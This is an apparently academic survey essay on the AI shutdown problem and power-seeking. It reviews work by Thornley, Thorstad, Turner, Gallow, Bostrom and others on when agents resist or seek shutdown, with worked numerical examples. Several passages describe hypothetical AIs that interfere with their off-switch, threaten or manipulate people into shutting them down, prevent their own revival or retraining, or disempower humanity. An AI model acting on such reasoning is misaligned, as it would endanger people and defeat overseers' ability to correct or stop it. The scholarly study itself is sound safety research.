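The easiest way for an agent to get itself shut down may be through people. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues objected to shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would have reason to manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish the worry that this manipulation might harm people from the worry that it might succeed so often that the AI would be useless.

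In their 2023 draft, they replied that successful manipulation would only result in the AI being shut down, after which people could start again with another one. Several readers were unconvinced. One compared the problem to "suicide by cop", because an AI given a hard task may find it far easier to fail catastrophically, so that people shut it down, than to do the work. This reader saw no compelling reason why the AI would only threaten harm, since it might carry out a threat as long as it could do more harm if left running.

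Another reader asked why this was worse than extortion by any other AI. The objector compared it with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless people give it $100 for a staples factory. People would try to turn that AI off, which would prevent it from making staples, so it has some reason not to threaten them. An AI that makes the same threat to get itself shut down has no such reason, because being turned off is what it wants. People can also trust it to keep the bargain, since it can do no further harm once it is off. They therefore have more reason to give in, which makes the threat more attractive to the AI.

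The published paper has better replies. Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a sign that the designers built the environment badly, and suggest that the designers could correct it after a safe failure. If an AI that should produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones to get itself turned off, its makers could build the next version so that this no longer works. They could also respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which would reduce the AI's computing power until it could neither manipulate anyone nor speed up the process, but would stop just short of turning it off. (The draft had a harsher idea, an AI that wants a "happy shutdown" and wants to avoid a "sad" one, which people could use to threaten it.) Developers could also use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods and give the AIs they release other goals, although the released AIs would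 then have no tripwire.

These replies are convincing where the first failure is minor. A disturbing picture does little damage, and the AI's makers learn something from it. But if an AI's quickest route to shutdown is to cause a disaster, its makers may learn what was wrong with the environment too late. Goldstein and Robinson don't claim to have shown that a suitable environment is possible for every AI, and they accept that no environment might be able to contain a superintelligent AI. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist being given a different goal, since it would then be less likely to shut down.

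### Adding a constant to every reward

An agent's attitude to its own death can change even if its ranking of everything it might do while alive stays the same. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that learns from rewards, and a related agent that already knows how its environment works. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but they can use it to prove general results.

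In Martin and colleagues' model, an agent receives an observation and a reward after each action. It dies if it receives nothing further and so can't act again. The probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that it dies. If they add up to 0.95, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step.

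Suppose an agent can either die now or live for three more steps with a reward of 0.6 at each. Ignoring discounting, living is worth 1.8 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 but dying is still worth 0, so it dies. Martin and colleagues prove this more generally for the agent that knows its environment. If all possible rewards are zero or more and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

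The result is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent chooses. It does here because a dead agent receives no rewards, so the number is added only for steps the agent survives. A positive constant therefore rewards each step of survival, and a negative constant penalizes it. If the designers instead model death as an explicit state and subtract 1 from its reward as well, the agent's total reward over the same three steps is -3 if it dies and -1.2 if it lives, so it chooses life again.

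Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that designing a relatively safe way for it to die is a significant challenge. The theorem about negative rewards applies only when certain, immediate death is available. Otherwise, the agent may have reason to gain enough power to make such a death available, or to make its remaining life less unpleasant. Death is also permanent in the model. If someone could revive the agent, the negative rewards would start again, so it would have reason to prevent its revival.

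### When does an agent interfere with its own off-switch?

The reward-shift result is about agents that maximise expected reward. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a theorem that also covers many agents that don't. In the theorem's setup, an agent has a button that shuts it down immediately if someone presses it. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely by trying to prevent it, or make a press more likely by trying to cause it. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, not what would happen after a press or without one.

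Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it expects to follow.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
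- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it likes equally.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.

According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.2 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If the agent values running at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected values of these options are 7, 8.8 and 4.6 respectively, so it tries to prevent a press. If it values running at 4 and shutting down at 10, the expected values are 7, 5.2 and 9.4, so it tries to cause one.

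The theorem would not apply to the agent if it had no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts between lives of equal length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare the lives in every pair and its preferences are transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six pairs.

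Another of Thornley's theorems concerns patient agents, which will accept a loss now for a gain later. For example, an agent might prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Given some modest assumptions, it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The theorem also allows for patient agents that prefer shutdown and will accept a loss to cause it, so Thornley's results cover shutdown-seeking agents too. Such an agent could try to get its shutdown button pressed by means ranging from a polite request to blowing up a building.

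### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to using Thornley's proof as evidence that people couldn't shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, though he doesn't dispute the proof itself. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when Thorstad asks. It has an unconditional preference for eating the thing and a conditional preference for dropping it if Thorstad asks.

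Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person may ask it to. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to shut down. The theorem still applies to this agent, but it now implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed. Resisting shutdown would also now mean defying a request. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see a difference between obeying and defying, even if what happens afterwards is the same, so it no longer meets Thornley's last assumption.

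Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He doubted that anyone could confirm the dislike was strong and general enough, since an agent might also use misleading arguments, decoy buttons or copies of itself that ignore the button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He argues that getting from the theorem to catastrophe requires showing that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic request.

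Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the theorem alone establishes the danger. It doesn't help with the sand counter, which would treat a request to shut down only as a warning that someone may press the button, and so would have more reason to guard the button. For an agent that wants only to shut down, the difficult request is to keep running. It would agree only if that helped it shut down later, though an agent that also respected people's wishes might agree because they asked.

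### What the agent's own act can settle

These cases suggest that a goal favours power when the agent can't fully achieve it by its own immediate act, because it also depends on what happens afterwards. An agent with its switch in reach can achieve "I stop now", and an idle agent can achieve "I perform no act now" by staying idle. Neither can control what its makers will do next year by its immediate act alone, so "I am never restarted" and "nothing disturbs my rest" give it reason to influence them. "I own nothing" is a borderline case, because somebody might later leave the agent a house, but the agent could give that away too.

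The answer can change with the situation, since an agent whose off switch is behind a locked door can't achieve even the goal "I stop now" by itself. Even when a goal depends on later events, power isn't always worth seeking. In the example with the makers, the agent stopped at once if the penalty for delay was more than 0.09.

The test also doesn't measure harm. If an agent can stop immediately only by setting off a bomb, it can achieve its goal on its own and has no reason to gather power first, but the people nearby are in as much danger as they would be if it gathered power.

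## Why can a trivial goal make power useful?

An agent can achieve the goal "I stop now" in a single act, but counting the sand on a beach takes time. Suppose the beach holds a trillion grains and the agent has one scanner, which counts a thousand a second. The count will take about 32 years. If each year brings a 2 per cent chance that a storm, a breakdown or building work permanently ends the project, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.98³², or about 52 per cent. With a hundred scanners it would finish in under four months, and its chance would rise above 99 per cent. If it cares only about finishing and can get the scanners quickly, it should try to get them even at a 40 per cent risk of ending the project, because its chance of finishing would still be about 0.6 × 0.99, or 59 per cent.

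Power is useful here, even though nobody else needs the total, because the job takes a long time and other people and things can interrupt it.

Bostrom also imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has infinitely many decimals, so an agent that wants as many as possible never finishes and can always use another computer. Bostrom concludes that in many situations this agent would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The agent might behave well for years, because people supply its electricity and cooperating with them gets it the most digits. But it would try to destroy humanity as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

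He argues similarly that an agent with a "fairly unbounded" goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its own mind, because it might gain enough of a lead to shape the future as it liked. An obvious remedy would be to give the agent a goal with a fixed and modest target.

### Checking 32 paperclips

Bostrom's example of a modest goal is making 32 paperclips. An agent could do this in an afternoon but, like Goldstein and Robinson's paperclip maker, it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It could use more resources to check its work and correct any mistakes.

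Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the finished batch, and that each check, with any repairs, cuts this chance to a tenth of what it was. Suppose also that making a check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 percentage points of its chance of success.

| Check | Chance of error before | Chance of error after | Gain in percentage points | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
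| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 | −0.041 |

The agent stops after two checks. If checking had no downside, it would never stop, because each further check would bring some gain, however small. Bostrom includes this condition, claiming only that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost" and no alternative had a higher expected utility.

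Reducing the loss from each check adds few checks. If the loss falls tenfold, to 0.005 percentage points, the agent carries out a third check and then stops, because a fourth would gain only 0.0009 points. Each further tenfold reduction adds one more check. The agent would keep checking forever only if checking involved no loss, or if the loss from each successive check kept falling about as fast as the gain.

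The downside of another check also has to matter to this agent. If it only wants to have made 32 good paperclips, a large electricity bill doesn't matter to it. But if each check had a 1 in 2,000 chance of permanently ruining the batch, each one would lower the agent's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. If the agent also wanted the paperclips to last, it would need to protect them from rust, thieves and people who want to use them.

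A fixed target therefore limits how many paperclips the agent wants, but not how much effort it puts into being sure of them.

### When a faster vehicle isn't worth getting

Gallow describes an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible. A detour wastes time if the agent has only one delivery to make, but it can be worthwhile if the agent has more.

Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes, but the agent could first spend 60 minutes getting a faster vehicle that cuts each trip to 5 minutes. For a single delivery, the milk would arrive after 65 minutes with the vehicle instead of 20 without it. Ten deliveries in a row would take 200 minutes without the vehicle and 60 + 10 × 5 = 110 minutes with it. The two plans take equally long for four deliveries, and getting the vehicle is faster for any more than that.

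This assumes the agent wants to finish the whole round as early as possible. If it wants to minimize the average customer's wait, getting the vehicle helps only when there are more than seven deliveries, because the first few customers have to wait while the agent gets it. If it cares only about the first customer, getting the vehicle never helps, though the task is equally trivial in all three cases.

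Gallow writes that an agent calculating digits of pi might not want to take the time to repurpose the atoms of humanity, and that we shouldn't assume otherwise. Its choice depends on exactly what it wants. Suppose a year's break would make it ten times as fast. If it wants to calculate as many digits as possible, the break is worth taking as long as it has more than about 13 months left, including the break. If it wants to be calculating at every moment, no increase in speed could make up for the break. But even this agent might be able to look for more computers without stopping, by using one of its computers to search while the rest keep calculating.

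Five features of these goals and situations make power useful, and a small change can remove each of them.

| Feature | Why it makes power useful | A similar goal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended quantity | More resources always bring a little more of what the agent wants | Calculate a thousand digits of pi |
| Long horizon | Slow investments have time to pay off | Count as many grains as possible before noon |
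| Uncertainty about success | Further checks raise the chance of success | Make one attempt at 32 paperclips |
| Vulnerability to interference | Control over others protects the work | Count the grains in a jar that nobody else wants |
| Low cost of further means | Even tiny gains are worth having | Deliver one carton of milk as soon as possible |

Removing one feature may not be enough. An agent that wants a thousand digits of pi may still doubt that they are all correct, so it is in the same position as the agent with 32 paperclips.

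### Rather than what?

On a view that almost all philosophers accept, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case depends on what "promotes" means. Bostrom's wording suggests that an act promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. But there has to be some baseline above which it raises that chance, and Sharadin finds problems with all the usual candidates:

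- **Doing nothing.** Artie wants a job at Princeton and will get it as long as he does nothing. Doing nothing can't raise his chance above what it would be if he did nothing, so it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, even though it gets him the job.
- **Not doing the act.** Artie will get the job if he writes to either the chair or the dean, and if he didn't write to the chair he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chance, even though it guarantees him the job.
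- **The chance just beforehand.** Artie now wants tenure. He is 88 per cent likely to publish regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure. He is 10 per cent likely to publish sporadically, which would give him a 75 per cent chance, and 2 per cent likely never to publish, which would give him almost none. His overall chance is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent, so it would count as working against tenure, which seems absurd.

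Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal of getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we specify the alternative. If the alternative is no resources, the claim is very plausible. But Sharadin argues that this makes an agent dangerous only when it has to choose between extreme resources and none, and that people could prevent that choice by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. If the alternative is a moderate amount, the claim is false for many goals, though it would be alarming if true. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store right now is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class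 should avoid extreme wealth.

He illustrates the mistake with a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Counting one more grain of sand does this for the sand counter, but acquiring another scanner does not. This account would defeat Bostrom's argument, but it would also imply that travellers have no reason to buy train tickets, since buying a ticket doesn't in itself make the world more like one in which they have arrived. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually also appeal to raising probabilities, which brings back the question of the baseline.

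His comparative account counts against the claim that extreme resources help with "almost any" goal, but it is a much weaker objection to Bostrom's examples. An agent that maximises expected utility compares each option with all the others, so it doesn't need anyone to specify an alternative. A basic income would satisfy the person who wants gum, but the agent calculating pi could still use more resources.

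Sharadin replies that even if open-ended goals like calculating pi favour extreme resources, Bostrom would have to show that such goals make up a large enough share of the goals superintelligent agents might have. Like Gallow, he also distinguishes between having resources and pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and some of the ways it can fail are more devastating.

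The point about pursuit works better for goals with a threshold than for goals without one. Suppose a modest plan gives an agent a 95 per cent chance of calculating a trillion digits. An ambitious plan gives it a 10 per cent chance of calculating a thousand trillion, but otherwise it is destroyed before it calculates any. An agent that wants at least a trillion digits chooses the modest plan, which is more likely to produce them. An agent that values every digit equally chooses the ambitious plan, because its expected yield is 100 trillion digits rather than 0.95 trillion. It would do so unless the chance of success were below about one in a thousand. Sharadin asks which act makes the agent more likely to satisfy its goal, but an agent that always wants more digits can never satisfy its goal completely.

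Bostrom could also argue that extreme wealth does very slightly promote the goal of getting gum, because the store might be about to close or the till might be broken, and someone with a million dollars could do more about it. Sharadin could accept this, since he suspects that dangerous instrumental reasons, if they exist, are usually extremely weak. For easy goals, then, they disagree about whether a tiny gain is worth what the agent must give up to get it.

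### What counts as a cost?

People often accumulate wealth for comfort or status, but Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent could have other reasons to want resources, even with no rivals. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including backup copies and defences. He therefore calls it "entirely unwarranted" to expect the agent to be content with a modest amount, such as just the computers it needs to run its own mind.

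Bostrom also expects expansion to take very little effort. With one successful launch of a self-reproducing probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the materials it finds, an agent could gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even for small gains. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use the resources of other star systems to work out better ways of arranging the planet and to defend it. He thinks this might go on indefinitely, even with steeply diminishing returns, because the effort needed to expand would keep falling too. The checks in the paperclip example would never end only if the effort kept falling in this way.

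Gallow's point that drawbacks depend on an agent's desires applies here too, since an agent might hate waiting or object to filling the galaxy with machines.

This is a good reply to someone who generalises from pi to all possible goals. It is less effective against the examples themselves, because they specify what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about how many digits it calculates has no reason to avoid spending money, using electricity or ignoring people's objections, unless doing so would leave it with fewer digits.

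Delay can still count against expanding if the agent prefers digits now to digits later. Suppose launching a probe uses up resources worth 1 unit and brings in resources worth 100 units a thousand years later. If the agent discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a year, the return is worth about 37 units today, so it launches the probe. If it discounts by 1 per cent a year, the return is worth about 0.004 units, so it doesn't. Bostrom shows that constant discounting would not make an expanding agent stop later, because the agent discounts the resources a future probe would use as well as those it would bring in. For the same reason, an agent too impatient to launch a probe today wouldn't want to launch one later on the same terms. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an agent might not develop a technology.

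Tarsney offers a partial answer to Gallow that doesn't depend on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose one position is better than another in the sense that whatever the agent could do from the worse position, it could do from the better one with a slightly higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers. Tarsney proves that any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to reach the better position. He suggests that money, energy and computing power might put an agent in such a position, although he admits that this involves a lot of idealisation.

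The risk may have to be very small for seeking power to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of achieving its goal, and more computing power would raise this to 84 per cent, but trying to get it might reduce that chance to zero. The attempt is worthwhile if the risk is below about 4.8 per cent. If the extra computing power would raise the chance only to 80.1 per cent, the risk has to be below about 0.12 per cent.

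Tarsney also concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position is rarely better than another in every respect. For example, if the agent on the milk errand gets the faster vehicle, it can make ten deliveries in under two hours but can no longer deliver the first carton in 20 minutes. We therefore can't infer from Tarsney's result whether the agent will get the vehicle.

An agent's other values can also give it reasons not to seek power, as Thorstad's do at the bank. An agent that cared about people as well as pi might leave them in charge of their planet, but it could still be dangerous if one of its goals were open-ended. Suppose it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million units and every trillion digits of pi as a gain of one unit. It will then take over the planet if doing so would let it calculate more than a million trillion extra digits. Thorstad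 calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". It can't happen if the total value of extra digits levels off below a million units.

Calculating pi and buying gum are both trivial goals, but only an agent calculating pi could use the whole planet. An important goal can be dangerous too. Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone several tumours, because testing its compounds on everybody is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad replies that a superintelligent system need not understand instructions so crudely. But he is objecting to the system's narrow reading of the goal, and curing cancer is still a worthwhile goal.

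A goal can therefore be trivial, in that achieving it matters little, and still be harmful because of what the agent would do to other people while pursuing it. The agent with one carton of milk to deliver has no use for a faster vehicle, but if it cares about nothing else, it won't brake for pedestrians unless hitting them would delay the delivery.

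## How many possible goals favour power?

Sand, pi, paperclips and milk are hand-picked examples, so they can't show how common power-favouring goals are. Counting goals one by one doesn't help, because infinitely many favour seeking power and infinitely many favour leaving it alone. Anyone who claims that "most" goals favour power must say how to weigh the two groups. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues take a fixed set of values and count the ways of assigning them to the states an agent could reach. Gallow and Tarsney instead assign probabilities to the desires an agent might have.

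### An off switch and a door

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The environment is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A state the agent can never leave is called a "terminal" state, and it often represents being shut down.

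The smallest interesting case has an off switch and a door. If the agent presses the switch, it shuts down for good. If it goes through the door, it chooses one of two rooms and stays there. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the moment it spends in the doorway doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three places it could end up.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
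|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Door |

Two assignments favour the switch and four favour the door. Swapping the values of Off and Room A turns any assignment that favours the switch into one that favours the door, because Room A becomes the best state. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the door as favour the switch. The door has a majority because the two assignments in which Room B is best also favour it.

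The same argument works for any three values. If the values are 10, 0 and 0, one of the three possible assignments favours the switch and two favour the door. If they are 10, 10 and 0, one assignment favours the door and the other two are ties. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever values we start with, at least as many reassignments strictly favour it as strictly favour the opposite. "Most" in their theorems can therefore mean as few as half of the reassignments that aren't ties.

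The majority grows with the number of rooms. With three rooms and four different values, the switch is best in only a quarter of the assignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that in one small environment at least three-quarters of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown, up from at least half in the earlier paper. They also return to that paper's Pac-Man example, which keeps the maze and the ghosts but drops the usual scoring. They add that perhaps only one in a million state-based reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Death leads only to a "game over" screen, while thousands of different long-run outcomes remain reachable if Pac-Man stays alive.

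This result depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next state gets no benefit from the rooms beyond the doorway. It compares Off with the doorway itself, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues also give a formal measure of power, which is narrower than the ordinary idea. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

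Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

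If the six assignments are equally likely, Off has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. From the doorway the agent can take the better room, which is worth 3 in four assignments and 2 in the other two, so the doorway has a power of 16/6, or about 2.67. Going through the door therefore counts as seeking power.

An option with less power in this sense can be more likely to be the best choice, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. One route leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, and another to a place from which it can reach only two of the three. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the first place has a power of 3/4 and the second a power of 2/3. Yet the second route is best with a probability of 2/3, because the first is a detour for an agent that wants either of the end states they share.

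The measure also assumes that the agent knows how to get what it wants. Some ticket would win the lottery, but it would be odd to say an ordinary buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which measures only what the agent can achieve with the strategies it knows.

They prove less about conflict with people than their paper's title may suggest. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that real agents rarely behave optimally or see the whole state of their environment. Thorstad adds that an agent seeking power in their sense may just be putting itself in a better position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

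### What the goals are about

The six-row table assigns values only to the three places where the agent could end up. Suppose the agent could enter Room A either by asking a porter or by breaking the lock, and the resulting state would be the same. This model can't represent an agent that wants to be in Room A but objects to breaking locks, because a reward attached to the state can't depend on how the agent got there. We could include the way it entered in the description of the state, but that would add states and change the count.

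The majority of goals favouring the door can even disappear. In the formal model, every action in a terminal state leads back to that state, so an agent that is off still has actions, though they have no effect. In a two-move example, the agent first chooses the switch or the door, then left or right. After the door, left leads to Room A and right leads to Room B. After the switch, neither has any effect. If the agent cares about the complete record of its moves, it has four records to rank, two beginning with the switch and two with the door.

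| What the agent ranks | Items after the switch | Items after the door | Rankings that favour the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it ends up | 1 | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| Only its first move | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Every move, with or without effect | 2 | 2 | 12 of 24 |

The last row includes some strange goals, such as wanting to choose "left" while switched off. Ignoring them seems reasonable, but it makes the majority for the door depend partly on a judgement about which goals are worth counting, and that judgement needs a defence.

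The second row is harder to dismiss. Wanting never to act, never to break a lock or never to break a promise is a goal about one's own conduct. Some of the goals that work against power are of this kind, and so are many of the scruples that restrain people. A count of goals about states can leave such goals out entirely, but that doesn't show that they are rare.

### Dreamland

Thorstad changes the environment instead of the goals. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

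If Dreamland has three states and there are two rooms behind the door, a dream gets the highest of the five different values in three-fifths of the assignments. If Dreamland has a thousand states, a dream gets the highest value in about 99.8 per cent of assignments. The argument that most agents would avoid the off switch therefore also implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there.

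Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two uncomfortable options. They could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then people could easily remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are all much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this second reply, but accepting it means giving up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If a thousand dreams can count as one state, the number of states on each side of a choice doesn't predict what the agent will do.

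A defender could try to justify counting the rooms separately and the dreams together. For example, an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to prefer one dream about sheep to another, but one room may contain more wire than the other. That reason is plausible, but it relies on a view about what agents are likely to want, so this way of counting no longer follows from the layout of the environment alone.

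Thorstad also objects to the relabelling itself. Suppose an agent values Off at 3, Room A at 2 and Room B at 1, so it presses the switch. Four of the six reassignments would favour the door, but the agent acts on the values it has. The reassignments would matter if the agent could easily have had one of them instead, and Thorstad doubts that it usually could.

He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and only six would give helping the highest value. But this doesn't mean he had a three-quarters chance of becoming a criminal, because listing more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

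This is a good objection to treating the share of reassignments as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly accept it, noting that some reassignments may be much more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad goes further, arguing that a superintelligent agent could reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training was far from perfect. That claim is less certain, because an agent might learn what people consider right without caring about it. Whether training produces agents that do care is an empirical question.

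### Sampling desires at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and works out what it would then do. He calls the agent Sia. As in the expected utility formula, each outcome has a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and Gallow makes three assumptions about what we should expect these numbers to be:

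- We expect the same degree of satisfaction from every outcome.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some outcomes gives us no information about how much she values the others.

Gallow also distinguishes "small world" from "grand world" decisions. In a small-world decision, at least one outcome could follow from two different acts, because the description of the outcome leaves out which act Sia chose. In a grand-world decision, the description includes the act, so Sia can care about the act as well as its results. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions, since an agent calculating pi might object to the act of taking a break.

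His first result about random desires is that Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. The difference between their expected utilities is a sum of random amounts, each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is too. This holds however different the acts are. If Sia can either sit safely or play a single round of Russian roulette, her desires are equally likely to favour either, because random desires favour death over life half the time, absurd as that sounds for a person.

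With more than two acts, some can be more likely to be the best than others. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. With three acts, each has a one-half chance of being better than any one of the others, and learning that it is better than one doesn't make it less likely to be better than the other, so its chance of being better than both is at least 1/4. With four acts the minimum is 1/8. With twenty it is about 1 in 524,000, so the guarantee is weak when Sia has many options.

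### Three biases

Gallow finds three ways in which random desires still favour some choices over others. The first is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. For this result he also assumes that each outcome's value is drawn from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. An act with one certain outcome has the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random values, so it tends to be middling and is rarely the highest or lowest.

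Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares, and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.71. Suppose Sia can choose between two acts with certain outcomes and a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss has about a 30 per cent chance of being best, and each of the other acts has about a 35 per cent chance. If the coin toss were replaced by an act that spread its probability over more and more outcomes, that act's chance of being best would fall towards the minimum of 25 per cent.

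The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b. If she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she now prefers. She therefore compares getting a after changing her desires with the better of getting a or b without changing them. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

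The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In a game that Gallow describes, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes and she has to take the last one if she gets that far. The probability that the first prize is her favourite is 1/10, so she waits with a probability of 9/10. She is more likely to wait than to take the first prize whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or decides each day while predicting her later choices.

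Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such. Enhancing her own mind might leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she would choose afterwards. Keeping more choices open also isn't the same as staying alive. Suppose Sia is offered a game of Russian roulette. If she declines the first round, the game is over, but after each round she survives, she may stop or play again. A random Sia will probably play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing, even though someone who plays three rounds has only a 58 per cent chance of surviving. Gallow also doubts that Sia would need to eliminate humanity to have more choices, since other agents often force her to make decisions she wouldn't otherwise face.

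The roulette game is unusual because playing it is the only way to get further choices. In most situations an agent has more choices later if it stays alive, so Gallow's third bias should often favour survival, even though it isn't a bias towards survival itself. It may also often favour gaining resources, when they let an agent do more things. Gallow's results are consistent with this. He denies only that it holds in general, and says that we have to look at the particular decision.

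He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Tarsney, however, remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. If an agent has only two options and one is catastrophic, it is therefore not very reassuring that the agent has no bias towards either.

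### Where the models disagree

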